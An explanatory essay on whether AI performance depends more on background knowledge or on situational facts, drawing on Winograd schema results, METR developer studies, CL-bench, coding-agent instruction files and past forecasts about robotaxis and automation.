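In 2010 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test designed so that, as he thought, only a system with background knowledge could pass it. He named it the Winograd Schema Challenge, after an example in Terry Winograd's 1972 thesis. A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ by a word or two, which changes what a pronoun refers to:

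- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large.
- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too small.

"It" refers to the trophy in the first sentence and the suitcase in the second. As with the box and the pen, the reader has to know what fits inside what. The test uses one sentence from each pair, chosen at random, so a program that ignores the changed word will score 50% on average. People usually score between 92% and 96%.

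*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) describes how programs came to do well on the test. In 2016, six programs entered a contest on 60 pronoun problems similar to the test's, and the best scored 58%. In May 2019, a pretrained language model fine-tuned on pronoun problems scored 72.5% on the standard set of 273 sentences. By November, another had reached 90.1%.

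A language model can also take the test without fine-tuning. One method is to replace "it" with "the trophy" and then with "the suitcase", and choose the version the model gives the higher probability. GPT-3 scored 88.3% without fine-tuning. An earlier network with no pretrained language model, trained on about 1,300 easier pronoun problems, scored 56%. GPT-3 was far larger, so this comparison has the same weakness as the one between BLOOM and OPUS, but it suggests the same conclusion.

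Another early program answered 84.2% of its questions correctly when people prepared the sentences and entered the relevant facts by hand, but fewer than half when software prepared the sentences. This suggests that pretraining replaced this manual work.

One objection is that the language models succeeded by using word statistics. For example, in one sentence a tree crashes through a roof and the writer has to get "it" repaired. A model could choose "roof" just because "repaired" appears with "roof" much more often than with "tree". Researchers found that 37 of the 273 sentences were of this kind, too few to explain most of GPT-3's score. GPT-3 answered about 241 correctly, so even if it got all 37 from such associations, it still got about 204 of the other 236, or 86%.

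In 2021, Yanai Elazar and colleagues argued more broadly that lenient scoring, answers leaked into the training text, and subtler flaws in the sentences had all exaggerated progress. When they corrected for these, the models' performance dropped significantly. Kocijan and colleagues point out that this study covered only systems trained on labelled examples, so it doesn't directly apply to GPT-3's result. But leaked answers could still have affected that result, since the schemas had been on the web for years.

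Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues tried to build a harder version, called WinoGrande. Crowd workers wrote about 44,000 sentences, and a filter removed many that simple classifiers could answer from patterns in the wording. GPT-3's score dropped to 77.7%, while people scored 94%. By 2021, a model fine-tuned on WinoGrande and other common-sense questions had reached 91.3%.

Kocijan and colleagues found many flaws in WinoGrande. One question mentions round tables and square tablecloths, then asks which were square. The filter had also removed one sentence from many of the pairs. By their count, 56% of the remaining sentences were unpaired, and so had lost the protection that pairing gives against shallow clues. A model could also learn the crowd workers' habits from WinoGrande's thousands of training questions, as happened with the sentence pairs that Davis describes.

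Several of the authors had helped develop the original challenge, and they conclude that they were wrong to assume a program needs common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to. Models that chose the right answer often failed to pick the right explanation for it. A model might use the fact that large things don't fit in small containers to interpret a pronoun, but not to plan how to pack a suitcase.

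This is a good reason not to treat a high score as proof of common sense, but it is a weaker objection to the claim that general text can supply what a task needs, because the models did the task. Whether knowledge learned from text carries over to packing is a separate question, and robots are a better test of it. RT-2 chose a rock as an improvised hammer, which suggests that some of this knowledge carries over.

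### The octopus on the telegraph line

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that no amount of text alone can teach a system what language means. They define form as the visible or audible part of language, such as marks on a page, and meaning as the relation between a form and what somebody uses it to communicate. If E is the set of expressions and I the set of things that people intend to communicate, meaning is a set of pairs:

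M ⊆ E × I.

A system trained only to predict text receives examples of E and none of I, so they argue that it cannot learn M.

They illustrate this with two people on separate desert islands who talk by telegraph. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns to predict their replies, though it has never seen anything they discuss. It then cuts the cable and pretends to be one of them. It does well enough at small talk. When the other person describes a new coconut catapult and asks for suggestions, it can only send something vague, such as "Cool idea, great job!" When she is attacked by a bear and asks how to make a weapon from sticks, it has nothing useful to say. Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 a similar request, and it generated "You're not going to get away with this!"

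The essay *To Dissect an Octopus* says the reaction to their claim included "sometimes outright confusion". Some of the dispute is about the word "meaning", but several replies are about what a system could learn to do.

One objection is that text contains more than bare form. Bender and Koller say that a model trained only on Java code could not learn to run a program. Colleagues pointed out that public code includes unit tests, short checks that state what a program should output for a given input. Bender and Koller accept that these could teach part of the meaning, but only to a learner that its developers have equipped to recognise and interpret them. This condition seems too strict. A model trained to predict all of the code also has to predict the expected outputs in the tests, and it would do so better if it learned how the inputs lead to them.

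Others say that enough text would make up for the lack of direct experience. Bender and Koller answer that people always have new things to say, so the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many replies. This argument has the same weakness as Bar-Hillel's point about the chairs, because a learner that generalises doesn't need to store every case. The octopus also overheard only two people, while a language model's training text includes engineering manuals and advice about bears.

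Many current models learn from more than text, including images and people's ratings of their answers. Bender and Koller allow that such data could teach meaning, so their argument doesn't apply to these models even if it is correct.

Their argument is also compatible with good machine translation. They write that if systems trained only on separate texts in two languages came to translate as well as those trained on sentence pairs, this would seem to contradict their conclusion. But they also say that accurate translation may not require a system to understand either language. That possibility makes the argument hard to test by looking at what systems can do, and an engineer who wants a good translation may not mind whether the system understands the languages.

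The octopus example applies better to physical work. The octopus couldn't pick out a coconut from a row of objects, and a robot that had only read about wet glasses wouldn't know how one feels when it slips. Models that also learn from images can connect many words to things they have seen, but their physical knowledge may still be patchy. In Nvidia's 2025 test of questions about driving scenes, even the model with extra training on physical common sense got about a third wrong. The word-sense test from 2026 doesn't show how much physical knowledge models have, because it draws on physical or social knowledge only where that affects which dictionary entry fits.

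### One objective, many tasks

People sometimes cite language models as evidence for relying on task data. The models learned a great deal about the world just by predicting the next word, so a car might learn as much by predicting what the driver does next. If w_t is the word at position t, training minimises

−Σ_t log P(w_t | w_1, …, w_(t−1)).

This is a single objective, but the text comes from people doing thousands of different tasks, such as writing recipes, reporting accidents, complaining about suitcases and explaining the law. To predict all of this text well, a model has to learn some of what the writers knew. A model trained with the same objective on weather reports alone would learn only about weather reports.

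An OPUS model learns by predicting the next word of a translation. BLOOM has a very similar objective but learns from far more varied text, and it was much better at translating ambiguous words in the languages it had learned. The success of language models is therefore evidence for broad data, not task-specific data.

Camera footage in driving logs records much more of the world than a sentence pair does. It shows police officers, children and burst water pipes whether or not they affect the driver, so a network trained to predict the whole video would probably learn more than one trained only to copy the driver's path. But most of the footage shows cars keeping to their lanes, and it rarely includes anyone explaining why a street is closed.

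## Office and software work: facts that no training set holds

Suppose a consultancy asks an AI model to bill a client for a project. The model has learned from web text what an invoice is, how sales tax works and how to write a polite covering note. The list price is £10,000, but on a call last Tuesday the account manager agreed to take 10% off if the client pays within 14 days. The model can't have learned about this discount from web text, because the call took place after its training ended and nobody published what was said.

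Software has similar gaps. A payment program might wait two seconds between requests because one bank's old server rejects anything faster, and the code may not include that reason. A model asked to speed up the program could remove the delay, pass every test and break payments to that bank. The company could fine-tune the model on its old emails, which might supply the reason if an engineer had mentioned it. But it would have to train the model again whenever a call with a client brought new information.

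Office work is mostly text, and large language models already have broad general knowledge, so office work is a good test of how much situational facts matter.

### Missing facts or missing ability

Skycak, in *An LLM is like a Well-Read, Skilled Junior*, compares a language model to a talented junior employee who lacks the context that comes from years of work in a field. He finds models useful for collecting ideas and for building things that are already fully specified. He thinks most senior work lies between these two, and that much of the context it needs "isn't public knowledge". A junior given a senior project may never get stuck on a technical problem and be pleased with the result, but still build something that doesn't solve the client's problem.

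Some programmers go further and say that a model would do at least as well as they do if it had all the facts they have, though in practice it never has them all. When it fails, it has often done a slightly different task correctly. Thousands of users might type "tidy up this report" and mean different things by it, and the model has to guess what each one wants.

Others think weak reasoning is the main problem. They find that models contradict themselves in long discussions of a confusing idea, or make basic mistakes that no company document would prevent. Still others blame a lack of continual learning, which means learning during use and retaining what was learned. An employee who has billed the same client for a year knows how that client behaves, whereas a model with fixed weights carries nothing over from earlier jobs except any notes in its input.

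Missing facts don't fully explain Skycak's own experience. He also says that coding tools "choke" on logic that is uncommon in other people's code, which sounds more like a problem with the long tail of rare cases.

One way to separate these views is to imagine giving the model every relevant fact in writing. A model that lacked only facts should then succeed, while one that lacked reasoning ability would still fail. If the problem is continual learning, the model might succeed, but writing everything out could take longer than doing the job.

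### How a fact gets lost

For the discount to appear on the invoice, somebody has to record it, and the model has to have access to the record, look there or ask, and apply what it reads. Each step can fail. The account manager may never have written down what she agreed. She may have put it in an email account the model can't open or a shared folder it doesn't search. Or the model may read her note and take off the 10% but leave out the 14-day condition.

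To use invented numbers, suppose somebody records 80% of such facts, the model has access to 90% of those, it looks in the right place 80% of the time, and it correctly applies 70% of what it finds. The share of facts that affect the work as they should is then

0.8 · 0.9 · 0.8 · 0.7 ≈ 0.40.

A model that always looked for the facts it needed and never misapplied them would raise this figure to 0.8 · 0.9 = 0.72. The other 28% depends on the company's records and permissions, unless the model can ask somebody. An account manager can supply a fact that nobody wrote down, much as Waymo's remote staff can answer questions from its cars.

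### What maintainers know

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, has some evidence of how much context helps people. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) took five recent issues (bug reports or requests for changes) from one of METR's internal code repositories. They recorded how long the maintainers took to deal with them, and had skilled outside contractors attempt some of them. The maintainers then marked the results from 0 to 1.

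| Issue | Maintainer | Contractor | Ratio | Contractor's mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix a plotting step that crashes | 5 minutes | 81 minutes | 16 | 1.0 |
| Change how a statistical procedure weights its data | 20 minutes | 113 minutes | 5.7 | 0.25 |
| One half of a two-part request (contractor had a slight variant) | 5 minutes | 69 minutes | 14 | 1.0 |
| Add simple comments to ten files | 5 minutes | 93 minutes | 18.6 | 0.75 |

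The contractors took between 5 and 18 times as long as the maintainers. Over all four pieces of work, the contractors needed 356 minutes and the maintainers 35, a ratio of about 10. The ratio for the issue marked 0.25 is probably too low, because that mark means the maintainers would have required changes before accepting the work.

Situational facts don't account for the whole ratio. Some contractors lacked background knowledge and had to look up a statistical method or a data tool that the repository used. They also needed time to get started. In METR's other tests, contractors spent between a quarter and three-quarters of a short task reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Four comparisons from one repository also can't give a precise figure for software work in general.

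Kwa and colleagues gave the issues to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, which knew the tools and methods but struggled with the larger context of the codebase. None of their roughly 30 attempts to add the comments to the ten files succeeded. The contractors' times predicted the models' success rates reasonably well, but the maintainers' times did not.

Kwa and colleagues therefore suggest that their measure of AI ability better matches the work of a person with little context. In their main tests, the best model, o3, had about a 50% chance of completing a task that takes people 110 minutes. If o3 did as well on repository issues, it would have about the same chance of resolving one that takes an outsider 110 minutes and an insider about 6 to 22 minutes. Models have improved a great deal since then. Kwa and colleagues found that the length of task models could complete was doubling about every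 seven months.

The maintainers took an average of 3.5 minutes to mark each of the models' solutions. If a maintainer can resolve an issue in five minutes, using a model saves time only if explaining the relevant facts to it takes less than a minute and a half. Reusable notes make this easier, since notes that take 30 minutes to write and serve 20 issues take a minute and a half per issue.

### Trials with experienced developers

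Maintainers can also use AI tools themselves, supplying context as they work. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) tested whether this saves time in another METR experiment, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. They recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and randomly allowed or banned AI tools on each of 246 tasks. Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI. The developers had predicted that AI would save them 24% of their time, and after the trial they still believed it had saved them 20%.

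Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. One was "implicit repository context", the unwritten knowledge about a project that the tools did not use. Another was how well the developers knew their code, since AI slowed them down more on issues they knew better. Both findings fit the view that models lack facts, but the evidence on unwritten knowledge came from the developers' own accounts, and they had been wrong about whether AI saved them time. The AI's low reliability was another likely cause. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code.

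The slowdown is now mainly of historical interest. METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval: 38% less to 9% more). At that rate, a job that takes an hour without AI would take 49 minutes with it, compared with 71 minutes in the first trial. The new developers took 4% less time (confidence interval: 15% less to 9% more).

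METR considers these results unreliable and thinks the true time saving is probably larger. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have discouraged others from taking part.

The tools became more useful without anyone having to write down everything the developers knew. Newer agents may have recovered more of the context from the code, or they may have made fewer mistakes. The trials can't separate these explanations, because developers in both trials could correct the AI whenever it lacked a fact.

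Companies that use AI on their own code report much larger changes. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) calculates from this that coding agents have more than doubled its researchers' effective output, assuming each line is as good as before. He presents this as his own opinion, and others at METR disagree. Even if he is right, the gain doesn't show that agents could manage without Anthropic's staff, who know their own codebase and can give the agents the information they need.

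### Looking for facts

An agent may have access to a recorded fact and still not read it. Kwa and colleagues examined 32 failed runs by o1 and found that it had given up too early in half of them. It often submitted an answer before looking at all the code or information the task required. They also noticed that agents struggled when they had to seek out relevant information themselves.

Later models are better at finding information in files. Letta's *Context-Bench* tests whether an agent can retrieve information from data files and reason about it. In February 2026, two versions of GPT-5.2 had the highest score, 83%, while Claude Opus 4.5 scored 59%. Letta has an interest in the subject because it sells software for building agents, but it tests many companies' models in the same way.

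The test is easier than office work in that a question about the contents of some files gives the agent a reason to open them. An instruction to bill a client £10,000 gives no hint that a discount exists, and a two-second delay in a program looks like a simple inefficiency. The agent has to suspect that it is missing something before it will search or ask. Skycak's junior, who is pleased with a useless result, doesn't suspect this.

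### Using facts that somebody has supplied

Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), at Tencent and Fudan University, built CL-bench, a test with 500 contexts and 1,899 tasks. A context might contain the laws and past cases of an invented country, the manual for a new product or the results of an experiment. Experts wrote fictional material, altered real material or used obscure and recent sources, spending about 20 hours on each context and its tasks. The input contains everything the model needs to do a task without searching, so the test mainly measures how well the model applies new knowledge.

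Supplying the contexts helped GPT-5.1 a great deal, but it still failed most of the tasks. Without them, it solved only 0.9% of a sample of 1,000 tasks, according to *ContextGuard* (2026), a later paper. With them, it solved 23.7% of all the tasks, the best result among ten leading models. The average was 17.2%.

Part of the reason is strict marking. Each task has an average of 16.6 yes-or-no criteria, such as whether the answer gives a particular figure, and a model has to meet all of them. If a model met each criterion independently with probability p, its chance of solving an average task would be p^16.6. A score of 23.7% then requires

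p = 0.237^(1/16.6) ≈ 0.92.

So GPT-5.1 might have met about 92% of the criteria, or fewer if its mistakes clustered in the same tasks. Whether that is good enough depends on the work. An invoice with 15 correct details and the wrong price is still wrong, but a person could correct it quickly if they knew where to look.

Dou and colleagues sorted the failures by type, and a single answer could fail in several ways. GPT-5.1 ignored something in the context in 55.3% of its failures, misapplied something in 61.5% and broke a formatting instruction in 35.3%. Models with higher scores tended to ignore less, but every model misapplied something in 60% to 66% of its failures, so even the best ones often found the right material and then used it incorrectly.

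In one task, a user asked for an urgent drone delivery of hazardous goods in gusting wind, and told the model to use a nonexistent command to skip the safety checks. The model had the drone software's manual as context. Gemini 3 Pro correctly refused to use the made-up command. But its alternative plan left out the command that requests airspace, which the manual required, and didn't specify which drone to use or where to send it. Its response met two of the four criteria.

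The models did worst on tasks that required working out a rule from data or reasoning inside a simulation, solving 11.8% of them on average. This suggests that reasoning is part of the gap, since the models had the facts but had to draw the conclusion themselves. More reasoning time helped only a little. GPT-5.1 solved 21.2% of tasks at its low reasoning setting and 23.7% at its high one.

The criteria rarely demanded anything that a reader could not have known. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) reports a check of about 17,500 required items, which traced 95.5% to the task or its context. Only 0.4% were impossible to derive, and most of the rest came with too little text to judge. The researchers also tried twelve methods for helping models use a context, and none did much better than giving the model the whole text.

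*ContextGuard* points out that a model can follow the main line of reasoning and still miss a few requirements scattered through a long document. Training can help, though the gains so far are small. In *Context-CoT* (2026), training a small model on examples of reasoning from a supplied context raised its CL-bench score from 9.06% to 12.85%.

It is hard to tell how much newer models have improved. AnotherWrapper's *Cl Bench*, a secondhand ranking from December 2026, lists Tencent's Hy3 first with 23.8%, almost the same as GPT-5.1's earlier score. But the third-place model has only 14.8%, so the ranking must omit most of the models that Dou and colleagues tested. It may also omit stronger new ones. Tencent helped create the benchmark.

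GPT-5.2 scored 83% on Letta's test and 18.1% on CL-bench. The tests are marked differently, so the scores are hard to compare, but they are a reason not to assume that a model that can find a fact will also use it correctly. CL-bench also supplies tidier text than most offices have. *CL-bench Life* (2026) describes 405 tasks based on messages, revised documents and records of people's activities, and reports that they were highly challenging for ten leading models.

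### Instruction files for coding agents

Programmers often try to supply missing context in a file, usually named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, that a coding agent reads at the start of each job. The file may describe how the code is organised, which commands to run and what style to follow. More than 60,000 public repositories have one. Such a file records the context and gives the agent access to it, and the agent doesn't have to search for the file because it receives it automatically.

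Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, tested whether these files help. They collected 138 tasks from 12 little-known repositories whose developers had written instruction files. Four coding agents attempted each task with no file, with the developers' file and with a file generated by an AI model. The developers' files raised the success rate by an average of 2.4% and the generated files lowered it by 2%, but both differences are small enough to be chance. The generated files also raised the cost of each task by 23%.

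The agents did follow the instructions. They used one installation tool 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it, and almost never when it didn't. They also ran more tests and read more of the code, which explains much of the extra cost. But descriptions of how the code was organised did not help them reach the relevant files sooner. An agent can get that information by looking at the code, so a description adds little.

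The study's design may also hide some of the benefit. Many of the original requests were vague, so Gloaguen and colleagues had a model rewrite them with the expected behavior and other details, using the real solution as a guide. This made the tasks fair to mark, but it also supplied much of what a requester normally leaves unsaid. They counted a task as solved if the code passed its tests. Becker and colleagues found that agents on their developers' projects often got the main functionality right but left out documentation or broke the style rules. An instruction file could correct such faults without changing the success rate that Gloaguen and colleagues measured.

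In *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, Khatri (2026) ran a smaller test with 17 tasks from three repositories. Claude Code passed 53.3% of its runs without the instruction file and 55.6% with it, while Codex passed 58.8% without it and 56.9% with it. This is weak evidence that the files have no effect, because by Khatri's calculation a test of this size would fail to detect even a 30-point improvement 43% of the time.

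Khatri also looked at runs that had failed only a few tests, and concluded that the agents lacked skill rather than facts. In one, the software needed to renew a login token before it expired, but the agent wrote code that retried after a failure. Khatri calls this a poor design choice. The agent could also have lacked a fact about what the maintainers wanted, since both designs are reasonable in some programs. None of the near misses he retested passed when the agents were given the project's real instruction file, but general advice about a project may not settle a choice like this.

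One file did record that the full set of tests took more than 20 minutes, a useful fact that an agent might not guess. With the file, Claude Code ran the full set an average of 2.44 times per attempt instead of 3.67, and the time per attempt fell from about 45 minutes to 34. These reductions could be due to chance because there were only five tasks, and the agent solved no more of them with the file.

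Context may help more when somebody chooses it for the task. *CL4SE* (2026) reports that adding relevant context to the request improved results for nearly all the models and software tasks tested. The context included worked examples, which a model can imitate, whereas an instruction file often repeats what the code already makes clear. Khatri leaves open whether a file would improve success if it contained a fact the agent could not infer, such as why a program waits two seconds before paying a bank.

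## Predicting where AI will succeed first

A coding agent can't infer why a program waits two seconds before paying a bank, but it can often solve a programming puzzle that states everything the agent needs. Some people generalise from contrasts like this and predict that AI will succeed first at tasks where the input contains everything the right action depends on, and last at tasks where the action depends on outside knowledge. By this rule, AI should master Go early, because both players can see the whole board, and housework late.

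The rule is appealing because people could apply it to a job without knowing much about AI. Economists and roboticists have made forecasts from similar ideas for more than twenty years, so some are old enough to check.

### Rules that nobody can write down

In 1964 a committee of scientists and economists warned President Lyndon Johnson that computers would soon cause mass unemployment. In *The New Division of Labor*, Levy and Murnane (2004) explain why the committee was wrong. Forty years later, computers had taken over almost all mortgage underwriting, but they still could not cross a crowded room to take an apple from a bowl, which a four-year-old can do. Because computers could already play good chess in 1964, it was easy to assume that they would soon manage such a simple task too.

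The economists Levy and Murnane expected computers to take over work that people can reduce to rules. People would keep "expert thinking" (solving problems that have no routine solution) and "complex communication" (such as persuading and explaining). Their best-known example of work that would stay human was turning a truck left across oncoming traffic. They could hardly imagine anyone discovering rules that would reproduce what the driver does.

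Brynjolfsson and McAfee, in *The Second Machine Age*, call this the best research on the subject at the time, but note that within a few years Google's self-driving cars began to overturn its conclusion about driving. Left turns remained difficult. Popular Science's *Left turns are hard for self-driving cars and people alike* counts a left turn without a protecting signal among the hardest manoeuvres for any driver. An early article on Robohub reported that Waymo's cars often had trouble determining when to go, which surprised the writer because the cars' lidar had a range of 200 metres or more.

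That range should be enough. An oncoming car at 40 mph covers about 18 metres a second, so a five-second turn needs a gap of about 90 metres. The sensors record the gap, the speed of the approaching cars and anyone crossing the side road. The input therefore holds nearly everything the decision depends on, even though no driver could write down exactly how they judge a gap. Levy and Murnane thought the obstacle was stating the rule, but a system that learns from examples doesn't need anyone to state it. They would have made a better forecast if they had asked whether the input held enough information.

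*Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (Autor, 2014) starts from a similar idea, the philosopher Michael Polanyi's observation that people know more than they can tell. The economist David Autor thought this explained much of the history of computerised work. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2014), Autor considered two ways round the problem. Engineers can simplify the environment to suit the machine, or build machines that learn from human examples.

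Amazon's Kiva warehouse robots, which IEET discusses in an essay on Autor's argument, work in a simplified environment. They carry shelves to people, who pick out the goods. A robot needs to know where each shelf is, which the warehouse's computer records, but it doesn't need to know what the goods are. The warehouse therefore supplies the situational facts and removes most of the need for background knowledge.

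Autor doubted that either approach would go very far soon. In the version of his paper for a Federal Reserve conference, he called the challenges of automating tasks that require flexibility, judgement and common sense "immense". Waymo has since combined the two, using detailed maps and neural networks that learn from driving. Learning from examples has also gone further than he expected, at least in language, where models have done well on Winograd schemas and other tests that seemed to require common sense.

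### Brynjolfsson and Mitchell's criteria

In *What Can Machine Learning Do?* (2017), Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell listed eight features of tasks that suit machine learning. The task should have well-defined inputs and outputs, plenty of digital examples and clear feedback. It should tolerate some error and not require a detailed explanation of each decision. The relationship the system learns should not change quickly. The task should not require special dexterity or mobility, or long chains of reasoning that depend on diverse background knowledge or common sense.

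Brynjolfsson and Mitchell's condition about background knowledge is close to the rule, but it no longer predicts well where AI will succeed. Language models now write software, which often requires long reasoning and wide knowledge. Brynjolfsson and Mitchell were describing systems that learn one task from examples of it, and broad pretraining has since supplied much of the knowledge those examples lack. Their condition about change has held up better, as road closures and client discounts show.

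The list also makes the rule harder to test. A task that needs no background knowledge often also has plenty of data and clear feedback, so AI's early success at it doesn't show which of these factors mattered.

### Brooks's dates

Rodney Brooks published a list of dated predictions on 1 January 2018 and has scored them every year since. Most give the earliest year he thought something could happen. The table shows some of these, with his assessments from *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* and, six months later, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*.

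| Prediction | Earliest year | Brooks's assessment in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in one major US city, with free choice of pick-up and drop-off | 2032 | Seemed to happen eight years early, but with remote human help |
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | 2028 | Won't happen sooner, even with remote help |
| Laboratory demonstration of a robot that can get around almost any US home | 2026 | None so far |
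| Robot that helps elderly people physically with several tasks | 2028 | Won't happen sooner |
| Robot that carries a parcel from a van into a house | 2028 | Won't happen sooner |
| Conversational system with long-term context, in use | 2025 | He was too optimistic |

Brooks deserves credit for some of these dates. By his count, car-industry executives made 18 forecasts about self-driving cars that were due by the end of 2025, and none came true. When Elon Musk promised a million Tesla robotaxis on the road in 2020, Brooks predicted there would be none. But a forecast that something won't happen before a certain year can fail only if it happens sooner, so someone who gave 2100 as the earliest year for everything would also have a good record so far.

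The most informative case is therefore the taxi service that appeared eight years earlier than Brooks predicted. He doesn't count this as a failed forecast, because he meant cars that need no human help, and he says Waymo's service relies on three groups of people. Customer agents take reports from passengers, remote staff give the cars instructions, and gig workers deal with problems in the street. His definition fairly describes what "driverless" meant in 2018, but anyone who used his date to plan a taxi business would have been badly wrong. In July 2026 he relaxed the definition for his prediction about 50 cities, which makes that forecast easier to test.

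Some of the human help has nothing to do with context. Waymo pays people about $20 to close a door that a passenger left open, because the car can't close it itself. Missing context better explains other cases. Brooks describes an empty Waymo that tried three times to squeeze past a delivery truck with a nine-foot load sticking out of the back on his steep street. He kept walking towards the car to make it reverse. A person would have realised that the truck was going to be there for a while and turned round. Brooks thinks a remote worker eventually told the car to turn round.

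His record is not a clean test of the rule, because he says he bases his forecasts on how fast ideas, publicity and deployments usually spread. He used the same approach to predict that electric cars would not reach 30% of US sales before 2027, and their share in 2025 was below 8.5%. No one attributes that low share to the cars lacking knowledge. New technology often spreads slowly for ordinary commercial reasons, which could also explain some of the delay in robotics.

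### From slow robotaxis to slow general AI

In *AGI Has Been Delayed* (2019), Brooks also used driving to estimate when artificial general intelligence, or AGI, would arrive. A machine with all of a person's abilities could drive. If D is the date when machines can drive wherever people can, and G is the date of human-level general AI, then

G ≥ D.

Chris Urmson, who had led Google's self-driving project, expected driverless cars to spread over 30 to 50 years. Brooks took this as an estimate of D, which would put G no earlier than 2049.

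The inequality is sound, but it supports inferences in both directions. Someone with good reason to expect general AI by 2035 can conclude that machines will be able to drive anywhere by then. The argument therefore depends on having better evidence about driving than about general AI, and Urmson's figure was weak evidence. A reader quoted other interviews in which Urmson expected small deployments within five years and tens of thousands of vehicles on the road. The small deployments happened, but Waymo still had only about 2,000 cars in August 2025.

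Yarrow Bouchard makes a similar argument in *Self-driving cars aren’t nearly a solved problem* (2025). Bouchard sees no plausible reason why self-driving would remain unsolved if AGI were imminent, and expects generative AI to disappoint people in much the same way over the next five to ten years. Bouchard cites Waymo's fleet, which is small even though car makers agreed in 2018 to supply up to 82,000 vehicles. Bouchard had also once expected Tesla's approach to work, but Tesla made slow progress despite having more driving data than anyone.

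This is good evidence against the idea that enough task data can solve any problem, but weaker evidence about general AI. A robotaxi has to run its software on a small computer, respond within a fraction of a second and satisfy regulators, whereas a model that writes reports can run slowly in a data centre. General AI could exist for some time before anyone could run it in a car at a reasonable cost.

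Some of the evidence has also changed. Waymo's fleet grew by about 27% a year from 2020 to 2025, on Bouchard's figures, but its November 2026 recalls covered 4,488 cars, more than twice as many as 15 months earlier. Bouchard also mocks a forecast by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI would write 90% of code by the end of 2025. That forecast was wrong, but Anthropic (2026) reports in *When AI builds itself* that Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's merged code in May 2026. Musk's forecast of a million robotaxis was much further off. Five years after they were due, Tesla had announced plans for about 60 in Austin, each with an employee in the front seat. AI has progressed much faster in software than in driving, so delays in one are a poor guide to delays in the other.

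### Patel on common tasks

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Dwarkesh Patel instead argues that AI companies can train models on common tasks, but that jobs that bring new problems every day will be harder to train for. He describes reinforcement learning as a way of producing data. A model attempts a task many times, a program selects the good attempts, and the model trains on those.

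This works only if the model sometimes succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each attempt has a one in a thousand chance of success, a thousand attempts produce at least one success 63% of the time, but only 0.1% of the time if the chance is one in a million. Companies therefore pay experts to write examples first, which raises the chance of success. Patel mentions job listings for people who convert old documents into polished Word files and for lawyers who write realistic securities filings.

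On this account, the order in which AI masters tasks would depend on how much companies will pay to collect examples of each task, as well as on the nature of the work. But even a common task can depend on facts that no training set contains, such as the client's discount in the invoice example.

Patel counts software engineering among the jobs that keep producing unfamiliar problems. He would bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than now, largely because AI will make them more productive. Autor had already argued more generally that computers tend to make people more valuable at the tasks computers can't do. The outcome of Patel's bet isn't known yet, and it won't directly test what AI can do, because cheaper software could raise demand for engineers even if AI did most of the coding.

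### Eight tasks

The table rates eight tasks by how much they depend on each kind of external context. Background knowledge counts as external context here, even if a pretrained model already has it.

| Task | Background knowledge | Situational facts | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go | Little | None beyond the board | AI beat one of the world's best players in 2016 |
| Competition mathematics | A lot | None beyond the question | Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 |
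| Translation | A lot | Usually few | Language models do well, with more errors on rare senses |
| Software tasks | A lot | Few in a puzzle, many in an old codebase | Anthropic: over 80% of its merged code in May 2026 |
| Robotaxis in mapped cities | Some | Many, mostly from maps, sensors and staff | Brooks: on course for ten US cities in 2026, with remote help |
| Driving anywhere | A lot | Many, often without a map or staff | Brooks: no company claims it |
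| Warehouse picking | Little | Few, mostly on record | Brooks: suction grippers in use and much improved |
| Housework | A lot | Many, mostly unrecorded | Brooks: no laboratory demonstration of getting around a cluttered home |

The amount of background knowledge a task requires is a poor predictor of whether AI will succeed at it. Mathematics, translation and software all require a lot, but AI does well at them because people have written most of that knowledge down. Warehouse picking requires little, yet people still do much of the work.

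The situational facts a task depends on are a better guide to where AI will succeed first. Housework and driving anywhere depend on many facts that nobody has recorded in advance, and they are the furthest from success. Robotaxis in mapped cities need many of the same facts as driving anywhere, but a company can collect them for a limited area. Software fits this pattern if we treat self-contained problems and work on an old codebase as separate tasks.

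This is a weak test, however. Anyone who rates these tasks now already knows how they turned out and could easily adjust a doubtful rating to fit. Four of the tasks also take place on a screen and four in the physical world, so the simple forecast that AI will master screen work first would separate the two groups just as well. That forecast wouldn't explain why AI succeeds in warehouses before homes, or in mapped cities before everywhere else.

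### What a mistake costs

Other explanations could produce much the same order, and the best way to distinguish them is to compare tasks that differ mainly in one respect. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving AI work from 2017 to 2022, thinks the harm mistakes can cause explains much of the wait. In an interview quoted by Bouchard, he compares casual programming with production code. Both require similar knowledge, but production code needs far more reliability because a mistake could leak millions of people's personal details.

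Karpathy calls making a system reliable a "march of nines", because each additional nine, such as going from 90% to 99% or from 99% to 99.9%, takes about the same amount of work. He estimates that Tesla added two or three nines in his five years there, or one every 1.7 to 2.5 years. At that rate, going from a 90% demonstration to 99.999% would take another 7 to 10 years. AI could therefore succeed at two tasks a decade apart, even if they need exactly the same knowledge, because one requires much higher reliability.

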